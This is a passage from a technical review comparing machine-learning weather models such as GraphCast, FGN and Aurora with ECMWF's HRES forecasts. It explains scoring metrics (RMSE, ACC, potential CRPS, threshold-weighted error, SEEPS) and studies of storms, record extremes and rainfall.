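The WeatherBench 2 website presents results like these in scorecards. Each cell contains the absolute RMSE, and its colour shows the percentage difference from HRES at the same lead time. With the values above, GraphCast's Z500 cell for day 5 would contain 276, and its colour would show a difference of 276/308 − 1, or about −10%.

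The colour of each cell shows the percentage lead, so a paler cell can represent a larger absolute gain. GraphCast's 15% lead on day 1 amounts to 7 m²/s², or less than a metre of height, while its 9% lead on day 10, shown in a paler cell, amounts to 71 m²/s², or about 7 metres.

According to Google Research's captions, operational models on the scorecards are evaluated against the IFS analysis and all others against ERA5, so a single column can contain scores computed against different reference data. The machine-learning models are listed by publication date, not performance. Rain is scored with a separate metric instead of RMSE.

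The colours can mislead at long lead times because they show RMSE relative to HRES, and by then almost any smooth forecast has a lower RMSE than HRES. The ensemble mean, which has its own row, is a better baseline. Its RMSE falls below that of the single machine-learning forecasts between day 3 and day 6, depending on the variable. Before that point, a single forecast with a lower RMSE than both HRES and the ensemble mean improves on HRES by more than averaging ECMWF's ensemble does. After it, a cell can show a clear advantage over HRES even when the forecast's RMSE is well above the ensemble mean's.

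WeatherBench 2 fixes the targets but lets developers choose the input data, resolution and training, so it compares whole forecasting systems and cannot show which network design is best. Rasp and colleagues did not intend the scorecards as a ranking.

### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

Most of the leading systems are now ensembles. In *(Sparse) Attention to the Details*, Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues (2026) compared their model, Mosaic, with seven others on forecasts for 2022. The scores they report for the four ensembles are evidently those of the ensemble means.

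| Model | Z500, day 1 (m²/s²) | Z500, day 10 (m²/s²) | 850 hPa temperature, day 10 (K) | 2 m temperature, day 1 (K) | 2 m temperature, day 10 (K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES | 41.2 | 809 | 3.63 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| ECMWF ensemble mean | 40.9 | 622 | 2.76 | 0.59 | 1.99 |
| Pangu-Weather | 45.0 | 800 | 3.57 | 0.62 | 2.65 |
| GraphCast | 38.3 | 748 | 3.36 | 0.48 | 2.42 |
| Aurora | 38.1 | 668 | 2.98 | 0.47 | 2.20 |
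| GenCast mean | 39.2 | 608 | 2.69 | 0.46 | 1.93 |
| Mosaic mean | 36.8 | 610 | 2.70 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| FGN mean | 32.3 | 583 | 2.60 | 0.42 | 1.86 |

FGN, a machine-learning ensemble from Google DeepMind, has the lowest error in every column. On day 10 its Z500 error is 28% below that of HRES but only 6% below that of ECMWF's ensemble mean. The day 1 result is more impressive, because averaging ensemble members hardly helps that early. ECMWF's ensemble mean has an error less than 1% below that of HRES on day 1, while FGN's error is more than 20% below both.

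Mosaic reaches nearly the same day-10 scores as GenCast on a grid six times coarser. Its training took two days on eight graphics processors.

Readers need to check whether a table scores an ensemble's mean or a single member. Pereira and colleagues list single members for 2022, and a single FGN forecast has a Z500 RMSE of 816 m²/s² on day 10, about the same as HRES. The RMSE of FGN's mean is 71% of that, the ratio expected for an ideal ensemble. A single ECMWF ensemble member has an RMSE of 879, and the ratio is again 71%. FGN therefore leads ECMWF's ensemble by 6–7%, whether means or single members are compared. Comparing FGN's mean with HRES would include a gain that any good ensemble gets from averaging.

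The verifying field also matters on day 1. Pangu-Weather's Z500 error is 9% higher than that of HRES in the scores from Zhdanov and colleagues, who apparently scored HRES against its own analysis, but 4% lower in the scores that Pereira and colleagues give against ERA5 for the same year.

Other papers from 2026 report further gains, but they use different opponents:

- *GraphCast-Mamba* (2026) presents a model that adds learned corrections to a 1-degree version of GraphCast. In forecasts for 2023, it had a lower RMSE than the 0.25-degree GraphCast for all 12 variables tested from day 3.5 to day 10. On day 10, ECMWF's ensemble mean was still better on all 12.
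- *Xaurora* (2026) reports a lower RMSE than the stronger of two Aurora versions after about day 3. The Xaurora scores include an adjustment that estimates the error of an infinitely large ensemble's mean. For an ideal ensemble of 50 members, such an adjustment lowers the RMSE by only 1%, but for one of eight members it lowers it by about 6%.
- *Searth Transformer* (2026) uses the ACC limit of 0.6. Its model, YanTian, reaches that limit for Z500 after 10.3 days, compared with 9 days for HRES. FuXi's ACC of 0.645 on day 10 suggests that a model from 2023 already did about as well.
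- *One2N* reports a Z500 RMSE 28% lower than Pangu-Weather's, averaged over lead times up to ten days. However, the test ran Pangu-Weather in steps of three hours, so that a ten-day forecast took 80 steps. WeatherBench 2 uses the 24-hour version wherever possible and needs only ten. Errors build up with every step, so the 28% probably overstates the difference.

The advantage of machine-learning models over HRES does not extend to every local forecast. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) compared wind forecasts for the first three days with station measurements from 2016 to 2022. HRES had an RMSE of 2.89 m/s and GraphCast 2.94 m/s, a difference that was not statistically significant, and their ACCs agreed to three decimal places. GraphCast's training data include at least 2016 and 2017, which if anything should have helped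 it.

### The dispute over fairness

Critics of these comparisons object to the score itself, to the use of ERA5 and to the lack of statistical correction for physics-based forecasts.

Most machine-learning models that produce a single forecast were trained to minimise squared error or a similar measure, which gives them an advantage when forecasts are scored by RMSE. Gneiting and colleagues quote Olivetti and Messori, who argue that RMSE is therefore "not a fully independent benchmark". This concern reflects an older principle of forecast evaluation, that forecasters should know in advance which score will be used. The best single-number forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes under squared error, but the median under absolute error. A machine-learning model can be trained for the chosen score, whereas a physics-based model cannot.

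The objection to ERA5 is that many machine-learning forecasts both start from it and are scored against it. Starting from ERA5 also gives them the benefit of observations made after the forecast's start time.

Benchmarks use raw physics-based output, but forecast centres usually correct theirs statistically before publication to remove recurring errors. If a temperature forecast has an RMSE of 2.0 K that includes a constant bias of 0.8 K, subtracting the bias lowers the RMSE to 1.8 K. A machine-learning model learns much of this correction in training. Rasp and colleagues cite studies in which statistical correction improved the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of ensemble forecasts by up to 20%, and they consider corrected physics-based forecasts the fair baseline. Gneiting and colleagues add that machine-learning forecasts might also benefit from correction.

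The complaint about squared error applies less to the newest models. GenCast, FGN and Mosaic learn to generate a range of realistic forecasts rather than a single best guess, and they still have the lowest RMSE when their members are averaged. Zhdanov and colleagues trained a reduced version of Mosaic once on the CRPS and once on squared error, and the average normalised RMSE at six hours was 0.1705 and 0.1721 respectively. An ensemble mean is also a forecast tailored to squared error, so it is most fairly compared with another ensemble mean.

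#### Starting from operational analyses

The simplest way to answer the objection about ERA5 is to start the machine-learning models from the analyses that HRES uses. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues at ECMWF were the first to do this, in a 2024 study, with a version of Pangu-Weather trained only on ERA5. WeatherBench 2 now includes operational versions of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. Rasp and colleagues found that the scores of these versions were very similar to those of the versions started from ERA5, although only GraphCast had extra training on operational analyses. Starting from ERA5 therefore cannot explain most of the machine-learning models' lead at medium range.

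#### Lagged ensembles

Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) addressed the objection to squared error by building ensembles from forecasts with different starting times, as Subich and colleagues did with GraphCast. They did this for physics-based and machine-learning models alike and scored the results with the CRPS. For an ensemble whose members are random draws X and X′, and an outcome y, this is:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½·E|X − X′|

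The first term is the average error of the members, and the second reduces the score according to how much the members differ from each other. If the temperature turns out to be 10°C, a forecast of 12°C scores 2 K. A forecast of 8°C or 12°C with equal probability scores 2 − 1 = 1 K. A model that smooths too much tends to produce successive forecasts that are too similar, so the second term reduces its score too little.

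Gneiting and colleagues object that someone has to choose how to build the lagged ensemble. Some of its members also have shorter lead times than the forecast under test, so the method gives a much better score than ECMWF's real ensemble achieves. The method also doesn't solve the problems of different analyses and missing correction.

### Potential CRPS

Gneiting and colleagues propose a measure that applies the same statistical correction to every model and then scores the corrected forecasts. They call it the potential CRPS. For one variable and lead time, the calculation runs as follows:

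1. Take all pairs of forecast and outcome at one grid point. WeatherBench 2 supplies 732 for the year 2020.
2. Sort the pairs by forecast value and assign each value a probability distribution of outcomes. Choose the distributions that give the lowest possible average CRPS, under the condition that a higher forecast value never leads to a distribution with lower quantiles.
3. Average the CRPS of these distributions over all the pairs.
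4. Repeat this at every grid point and take the area-weighted average.

A toy case with four temperature forecasts shows what the second step does.

| Forecast (°C) | Outcome (°C) | Assigned distribution | CRPS (K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 11 | 9°C or 11°C, 50% each | 0.5 |
| 12 | 9 | 9°C or 11°C, 50% each | 0.5 |
| 15 | 14 | 14°C for certain | 0 |
| 20 | 18 | 18°C for certain | 0 |

The day with the 12°C forecast turned out colder than the day with the 10°C forecast. Since this breaks the required order, the method pools the two cases. The other two cases are in the right order and keep their own outcomes. The potential CRPS is the average, 0.25 K.

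The raw forecasts have an RMSE of 1.9 K. Adding 5°C to all of them raises the RMSE to 6.4 K but leaves the potential CRPS at 0.25 K, because the potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts. Damping the anomalies doesn't change it either. The worst possible potential CRPS is half the average difference between two randomly drawn outcomes, which is 1.9 K here. A forecast that always issues the overall distribution of outcomes gets this score.

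With so few cases, the fit is unrealistically good. Even with hundreds of cases, the measure is slightly optimistic because it fits the correction to the same outcomes it uses for scoring. Gneiting and colleagues recommend samples of a few hundred to a few thousand cases.

#### Four forecasts with the same information

Gneiting and colleagues used a simulation to show how much the RMSE can depend on which single number is issued as the forecast. They drew 10,000 values of an imaginary weather state between 0 and 10, and for each one drew an outcome from a skewed distribution that depends on the state. They then issued four kinds of forecast: the state itself, and the mean, median and 90th percentile of that distribution. All four rise together, so anyone who has one could calculate the rest.

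| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error | ACC | Potential CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather state | 10.00 | 6.21 | 0.641 | 3.52 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 0.648 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 0.648 | 3.52 |
| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 0.647 | 3.52 |

The highest RMSE is 64% above the lowest, although all four forecasts contain the same information. The ACC is nearly the same for all four, because linear changes to the anomalies don't affect it and the forecasts are close to linear functions of one another. In this example, it therefore protects against such differences almost as well as the new measure.

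Gneiting and colleagues then scored the same forecasts against the square of the outcome. The 90th percentile went from the worst RMSE to the best (432, compared with 438–442 for the others) only because its values are larger. The potential CRPS was again identical for all four forecasts.

#### GraphCast against HRES

Gneiting and colleagues compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using 2020 forecasts of sea-level pressure, 2 m temperature and 10 m wind speed at lead times of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days. All three models started from ECMWF's operational analyses, which were also used to verify the forecasts. GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS in all 15 combinations of variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES for pressure and wind, but HRES beat it for temperature.

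GraphCast thus still outperforms HRES when both start from the same conditions and receive the same statistical correction, at least for these three surface variables. When Gneiting and colleagues used the versions started from ERA5, the ranking for pressure and wind generally stayed the same. For temperature, the rank of HRES depended on whether ERA5 or the operational analysis served as the truth, and the differences were not statistically significant at very many grid points.

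The measure does not remove every benefit of training on squared error. Suppose that forecasts and outcomes at a grid point follow a joint normal distribution, with correlation r over time and a standard deviation of A for the outcomes. The potential CRPS is then:

potential CRPS = A√(1 − r²) / √π

Apart from the factor 1/√π, this is the lowest RMSE that damping can achieve. Like optimal blurring, the measure therefore removes the advantage of damping but not that of averaging over possible outcomes, so averaging could still account for part of GraphCast's lead.

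Gneiting and colleagues also found that the potential CRPS of HRES closely matches the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, so it can be used to estimate, with little computation, how good an ensemble built on a given model would be. At 7 and 10 days it underestimates the ensemble's skill, as expected if the ensemble contains information that a single forecast lacks. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adds weights for extreme values to the measure.

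### When RMSE and ACC rank models differently

In spring 2026, Garg and colleagues compared ten models but did not include physics-based forecasts. The models' Z500 errors ranged from about 24 to 39 m of height on day 5 (roughly 240 to 380 m²/s²), and from 65 to 89 m on day 10. The three leading models were FuXi, FengWu and AIFS. FuXi overtook FengWu by RMSE between days 7 and 13. All three kept an ACC above 0.6 until about day 10, while most of the others fell below that level between days 7 and 10.

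Garg and colleagues found that RMSE and ACC rankings differed at some lead times, and the scores from Pereira and colleagues contain a small example. On day 10 in 2020, GraphCast had a lower RMSE than PARADIS (734 against 748 m²/s²), but PARADIS had a marginally higher ACC (0.574 against 0.573). The identity between the scores implies that PARADIS had about 97% of the activity of ERA5 and GraphCast about 92%, which explains the gap in RMSE.

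Predicting weaker anomalies can also widen a model's RMSE lead without changing the ranking. In 10-day forecasts for 2022, Aurora's Z500 RMSE was 8% lower than GraphCast's (673 against 735 m²/s²), but its ACC was only slightly higher (0.588 against 0.565). If each model damped its anomalies by the uniform factor that minimized its RMSE, Aurora's RMSE would be only about 2% lower.

Damping both GraphCast and HRES in this way hardly changes GraphCast's lead in the 2020 scores on day 5, but roughly halves it on day 10, from 9% to 4–5%.

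## Studies of storms, extremes and rainfall

Damaging weather covers so little of the Earth that it barely affects a global score. A hurricane core with a radius of 200 km covers about 0.025% of the Earth's surface. If a model's wind error is 20 m/s there and 3 m/s everywhere else, the global RMSE for that day is 3.02 m/s instead of 3.00. A low global RMSE or a high ACC is therefore only indirect evidence that a model forecasts storms well, and researchers have to test storm forecasts separately.

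### Two storms of 2020

Rasp and colleagues compare forecasts of two storms with ERA5. Storm Alex brought damaging wind and rain to western Europe in early October 2020. In forecasts started on 29 September, physics-based and machine-learning models agreed closely with ERA5 for about four days, including on the strong winds over north-western France and northern Spain on 2 October. By 4 October, a pocket of low geopotential had broken away from the main flow and sat over the English Channel. HRES and the ensemble mean showed this reasonably well, but the machine-learning models predicted one continuous trough from Iceland to England. Smoothing is unlikely to explain their error, since the ensemble mean is smooth too.

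For Hurricane Laura, the most damaging hurricane of that season, HRES predicted the place and time of landfall almost perfectly up to five days ahead. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast also predicted the track well, although GraphCast's landfall was too far west. Both made the storm too weak in pressure and wind. The ensemble mean averaged several possible tracks and so lost the storm's strength and position. NeuralGCM agreed with ERA5 about as well as HRES did, so not every model with learned components made the storm too weak.

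A map of a single case often reveals more than a score, and one case can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often or why. For Alex, HRES and the ensemble mean shared a model and nearly the same starting analysis, while the machine-learning models started from ERA5, so either the model or the analysis could explain the missed low. Studies of the same event can also reach different conclusions. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 papers. In one, Aurora matched the US physics-based model GFS one day before the Texas freeze of February 2021 but fell increasingly behind it at lead times up to day 7. In another, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat HRES on the same winter storm at several lead times.

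### Why wind speeds come out too low

GraphCast's wind speeds are biased low, although its separate wind components are not. Keisler's 2022 model has the same bias, according to Rasp and colleagues. Averaging over possible outcomes is enough to produce this bias, even if the errors in the two components are unrelated.

Suppose the expected wind is 5 m/s from the west, and each component is uncertain by 2 m/s. Forecasting components of 5 and 0 m/s minimizes the expected squared error and gives a speed of 5 m/s. But the actual wind can also have a north or south component, which adds to its speed, so the average speed over all possible outcomes is 5.4 m/s. If the uncertainty grows to 4 m/s, the average speed rises to 6.8 m/s, while the forecast speed stays at 5 m/s. The forecast still has the lowest possible vector RMSE, but its speed is 1.8 m/s too low on average. Pangu-Weather may avoid this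 bias because its training covered steps of at most one day, over which winds are less uncertain. An ensemble avoids it if the user calculates the speed in each member before averaging.

### Cyclones and atmospheric rivers

Larger samples confirm the pattern seen in Laura. According to Messori and colleagues, GraphCast, GenCast, FuXi and Aurora generally predict tropical cyclone tracks better than ECMWF's forecasts or official ones, but machine-learning models are weak at predicting intensity. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three machine-learning models predicted the track as well as the GFS but, unlike the GFS, underestimated the low-level winds. For Typhoon Bebinca, a machine-learning model had a smaller track error than a regional physics-based model but a larger intensity error.

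Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, cite two broader evaluations that also found that forecasts persistently underestimate cyclone intensity or peak winds. DeMaria and colleagues (2025) tested tropical cyclone forecasts under operational conditions, and Dacre and colleagues (2026) examined storms in the northern mid-latitudes.

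Verifying forecasts against ERA5 can hide this fault. ERA5's 31 km grid is too coarse for the core of a hurricane, so a model that reproduces ERA5 perfectly will still make the storm too weak. Messori and colleagues report that conclusions about intensity can reverse when researchers replace ERA5 with best-track data, the estimates that cyclone specialists compile after a storm. Subich and colleagues largely avoided the weakness by retraining GraphCast to keep its fine detail, so the weakness is not inherent in machine learning.

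Forecasts of atmospheric rivers provide the most direct evidence that a model can have a good RMSE and still predict a damaging feature poorly. Atmospheric rivers are long, narrow bands of moist air that often bring heavy rain when they reach a coast. Forecasters find them in maps of vapour transport, the total amount of water vapour that the wind carries past a point. Machine-learning models match or beat HRES on the RMSE of vapour transport and on the location of the rivers. But the rivers they predict are too small, too weak and too smooth, and HRES detects rivers better, especially in the mid-latitudes at short range. On the US West Coast, HRES detected rivers better than five machine-learning models for the first four days. Aurora was the worst at detection despite doing well on RMSE.

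An atmospheric river counts as detected only if its moisture transport exceeds a threshold over a long enough area, so a forecast that slightly weakens the river can miss it and still have a small squared error. Messori and colleagues add that researchers designed many detection methods for physics-based output, which may favour HRES.

*Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) is a shared framework for testing forecasts of high-impact weather, meant to complement global scores. Its developers have run Pangu-Weather and the operational version of GraphCast on it. Studies are easier to compare when they use the same events, but a set of cases chosen because extreme weather occurred cannot be used to measure how often a model predicts storms that do not happen.

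### Scoring only the extremes that occurred

The same difficulty affects much larger samples. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for temperatures and winds in 2018 and 2020 that broke the monthly ERA5 records from 1979 to 2017 at each land grid point outside Antarctica. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, but one heatwave can produce thousands of heat records.

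Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The machine-learning models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with conditions outside their training data.

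Selecting cases by their outcome creates what statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose the record is 40°C and tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The chance of breaking the record is then about one in six.

| Forecast | RMSE over all such days | RMSE on record days only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38°C, the mean | 2.0 K | 3.2 K |
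| 41°C, the mean of the record-breaking outcomes | 3.6 K | 0.9 K |

A forecaster judged only on days when a record occurred does best by predicting a record every time, because false alarms fall on days outside the sample and don't affect the score.

The selection also explains part of the growing error. The forecast of 38°C is the best single-number forecast, but it is too low by 3.1 K on average when the temperature exceeds 40°C and by 4.7 K when it exceeds 42°C. Underprediction that grows with the margin does not by itself show that there is a limit to what a model can predict, as *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also points out.

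Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and ran other tests. In one, they scored only cases where HRES and the operational GraphCast both predicted a record, and HRES still did better. HRES also had fewer false alarms for the same share of records caught.

### One set of forecasts, several scores

Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, then tested how much the result depends on the score. They compared HRES with the operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, using forecasts from 708 start times in 2022 at lead times of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days. All four models started from ECMWF's operational analyses, and the team verified the forecasts against these analyses too. The grid spacing was 0.25 degrees, and the records again came from ERA5 for 1979–2017.

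The outcome-weighted error is the mean squared error over record cases only. The threshold-weighted error, which Taggart proposed in 2022, includes every case but counts only what happens beyond the record t. With forecast f and outcome o, a heat or wind case contributes:

- (f − o)² if both are above the record
- (o − t)² if the forecast missed the record
- (f − t)² + 2(f − t)(t − o) if the forecast record did not occur
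- 0 if neither is above the record

If the record is 40°C, a forecast of 38°C on a day that reaches 42°C adds 4 K² to the threshold-weighted error, and a forecast of 42°C on a day that reaches 38°C adds 12 K². The false alarm therefore adds three times as much as the miss, although both forecasts are wrong by 4°C. The false alarm adds nothing to the outcome-weighted error.

HRES generally had the lowest outcome-weighted error for all three kinds of record at every lead time. But its threshold-weighted error was considerably higher than that of all the machine-learning models at longer lead times, and Aurora's was generally the lowest. The ranking reversed because of the number of misses and false alarms. The table combines all five lead times.

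| Record | Model | Observed records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Forecast records per observed record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| Cold | Pangu-Weather | 94% | 43% | 0.10 |
| Cold | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 0.48 |
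| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES predicted 53 and produced 99 false alarms, while Aurora predicted 27 and produced 11 false alarms. False alarms accounted for 65–86% of HRES's threshold-weighted error, while misses accounted for most of Aurora's and Pangu-Weather's.

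Neither weighted error is neutral. The threshold-weighted error is lowest for a forecast of the mean, so it favours models trained on squared error. At longer lead times, Pangu-Weather often beat HRES on this score despite missing most records. Which kind of mistake matters more depends on the user. A cost–loss analysis that Messori and colleagues cite found HRES more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the damage it prevents, and AIFS more valuable where it is expensive.

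Biegert and colleagues also split the threshold-weighted error into miscalibration, which a statistical correction could remove, and discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts separate record cases from others. Most of the difference in error came from miscalibration. Discrimination was similar for all four models, though Pangu-Weather was the weakest. HRES no longer led consistently on a version of the potential CRPS weighted towards records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* used the same approach and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings.

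### Why studies of extremes disagree

In *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, Olivetti and Messori (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Zhang and colleagues. In forecasts for 2020, GraphCast had a significantly lower RMSE than HRES on hot, cold and windy extremes at most lead times. They also scored only extremes that had occurred, so the forecaster's dilemma cannot fully explain Zhang and colleagues' result.

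They counted the most extreme 5% of values, or one in 20, as extremes. These are much less rare than the heat records of Zhang and colleagues, which amount to about one case in 1,100. For their global scores, they also applied a single threshold to the whole world, so most of the resulting hot extremes must come from places that are always hot, where 40°C may be a normal afternoon temperature.

The studies also verified forecasts against different fields. Olivetti and Messori scored every model against ERA5. Zhang and colleagues scored HRES and the operational versions of the machine-learning models against HRES's own analysis, and the other machine-learning models against ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how the choice of field affected scores for two-day forecasts in 2020. On the same heat and cold records, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all had a lower RMSE than HRES against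 ERA5, but HRES had the lowest against its own analysis. For observed wind records, HRES had the lower error with either field.

The forecaster's dilemma also explains less of HRES's lead than it first seems to, because realistic variability alone cannot put HRES ahead. Suppose HRES were a random draw from the possible outcomes, and a machine-learning model predicted their mean. Given the starting information, the draw is independent of the actual outcome, so its expected squared error exceeds that of the mean by the variance of the outcomes, even on record days. In the 40°C example, the random draw has an RMSE of 3.8 K on record days, against 3.2 K for the mean.

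Several other factors could help explain HRES's advantage over machine-learning models on record-breaking events. HRES predicted too many heat records over land, which improves its outcome-weighted error. Some machine-learning models have such a low bias in wind speed that their forecasts fall below even the mean outcome. The definition of a record also matters. ECMWF's operational analysis has finer detail than ERA5, and in 2020 it exceeded the ERA5 wind records 338,235 times, over six times as often as ERA5 did. Many of those exceedances must reflect the difference between the two products, which HRES reproduces and a model trained only on ERA5 does not. This probably contributes to Pangu-Weather's 96% miss rate for wind records.

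Newer evidence from ensembles weakens the case that AI models are generally unable to predict records. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of heat records in 2022 with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Three days ahead, FGN scored 24% better than ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast scored 21% better. When checked against 5,778 weather stations, these advantages shrank to 10% and 7%. When checked against ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble did better at that lead time.

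Results for wind are less clear. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that three of four machine-learning ensembles beat ECMWF's on wind records, but two of those three lost their advantage in ten-day forecasts of winds far beyond the record. An event that sets a local record is not always new to a global model. GraphCast and AIFS predicted the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. Messori and colleagues cite an explanation that the models had learned from similar events elsewhere.

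### Rainfall

RMSE and ACC are poorly suited to rainfall because most days have little or no rain and a few have a great deal. Squaring the errors makes those few days dominate the score, and the location of heavy rain is also hard to forecast. Rasp and colleagues therefore use SEEPS, the "stable equitable error in probability space", which ECMWF and WMO adopted for routine scoring of deterministic rain forecasts.

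SEEPS classifies each day as dry, light or heavy. In WeatherBench 2, a dry day has less than 0.25 mm of precipitation. The boundary between light and heavy varies with place and time of year so that light days are twice as common as heavy ones. Each forecast of the wrong class adds a penalty that depends on p, the local share of dry days. The numbers below are for p = 0.7, where 20% of days are light and 10% are heavy.

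| | Observed dry | Observed light | Observed heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast dry | 0 | 1/(2(1 − p)) = 1.67 | 2/(1 − p) = 6.67 |
| Forecast light | 1/(2p) = 0.71 | 0 | 3/(2(1 − p)) = 5.00 |
| Forecast heavy | 1/(2p) + 3/(2(2 + p)) = 1.27 | 3/(2(2 + p)) = 0.56 | 0 |

The average SEEPS penalty is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for any forecast that always gives the same class, such as light rain every day. Tables usually show 1 − SEEPS, so that higher is better. WeatherBench 2 leaves out places where fewer than 10% or more than 85% of days are dry.

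Suppose a light day at this place brings 2 mm of rain and a heavy day 20 mm, with 5 mm as the boundary between them. A realistic forecast predicts the right number of heavy days but puts half of them on days that turn out dry, and predicts dry weather for the heavy days it misses. A third forecast replaces each value in the realistic forecast with the average rainfall observed on days when that value was predicted, so "heavy" becomes 10 mm and "dry" becomes 1.4 mm.

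| Forecast | RMSE | 1 − SEEPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 mm every day, the long-term average | 5.9 mm | 0 |
| Realistic rain, half the heavy days correct | 6.3 mm | 0.60 |
| Average outcome for each realistic forecast | 5.3 mm | 0.22 |

The realistic forecast has the worst RMSE of the three, worse even than a constant drizzle, but clearly the best SEEPS score. The averaged forecast contains the same information but loses most of its SEEPS skill because it never predicts a dry day.

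Rasp and colleagues found that SEEPS and RMSE ranked real rain forecasts in opposite orders. HRES had the best SEEPS of the models they compared, and blurrier forecasts such as the ensemble mean did worse. They verified the forecasts against ERA5 rainfall, so the exact values need caution.

Regional studies with other scores show a similar conflict. According to Messori and colleagues, Hasan and colleagues (2026) compared GraphCast with ECMWF's model and the GFS on rainfall over Bangladesh one to three days ahead. GraphCast had the lowest RMSE and the highest correlation, but for extreme rain it had more false alarms than either physics-based model and a lower critical success index (hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms).
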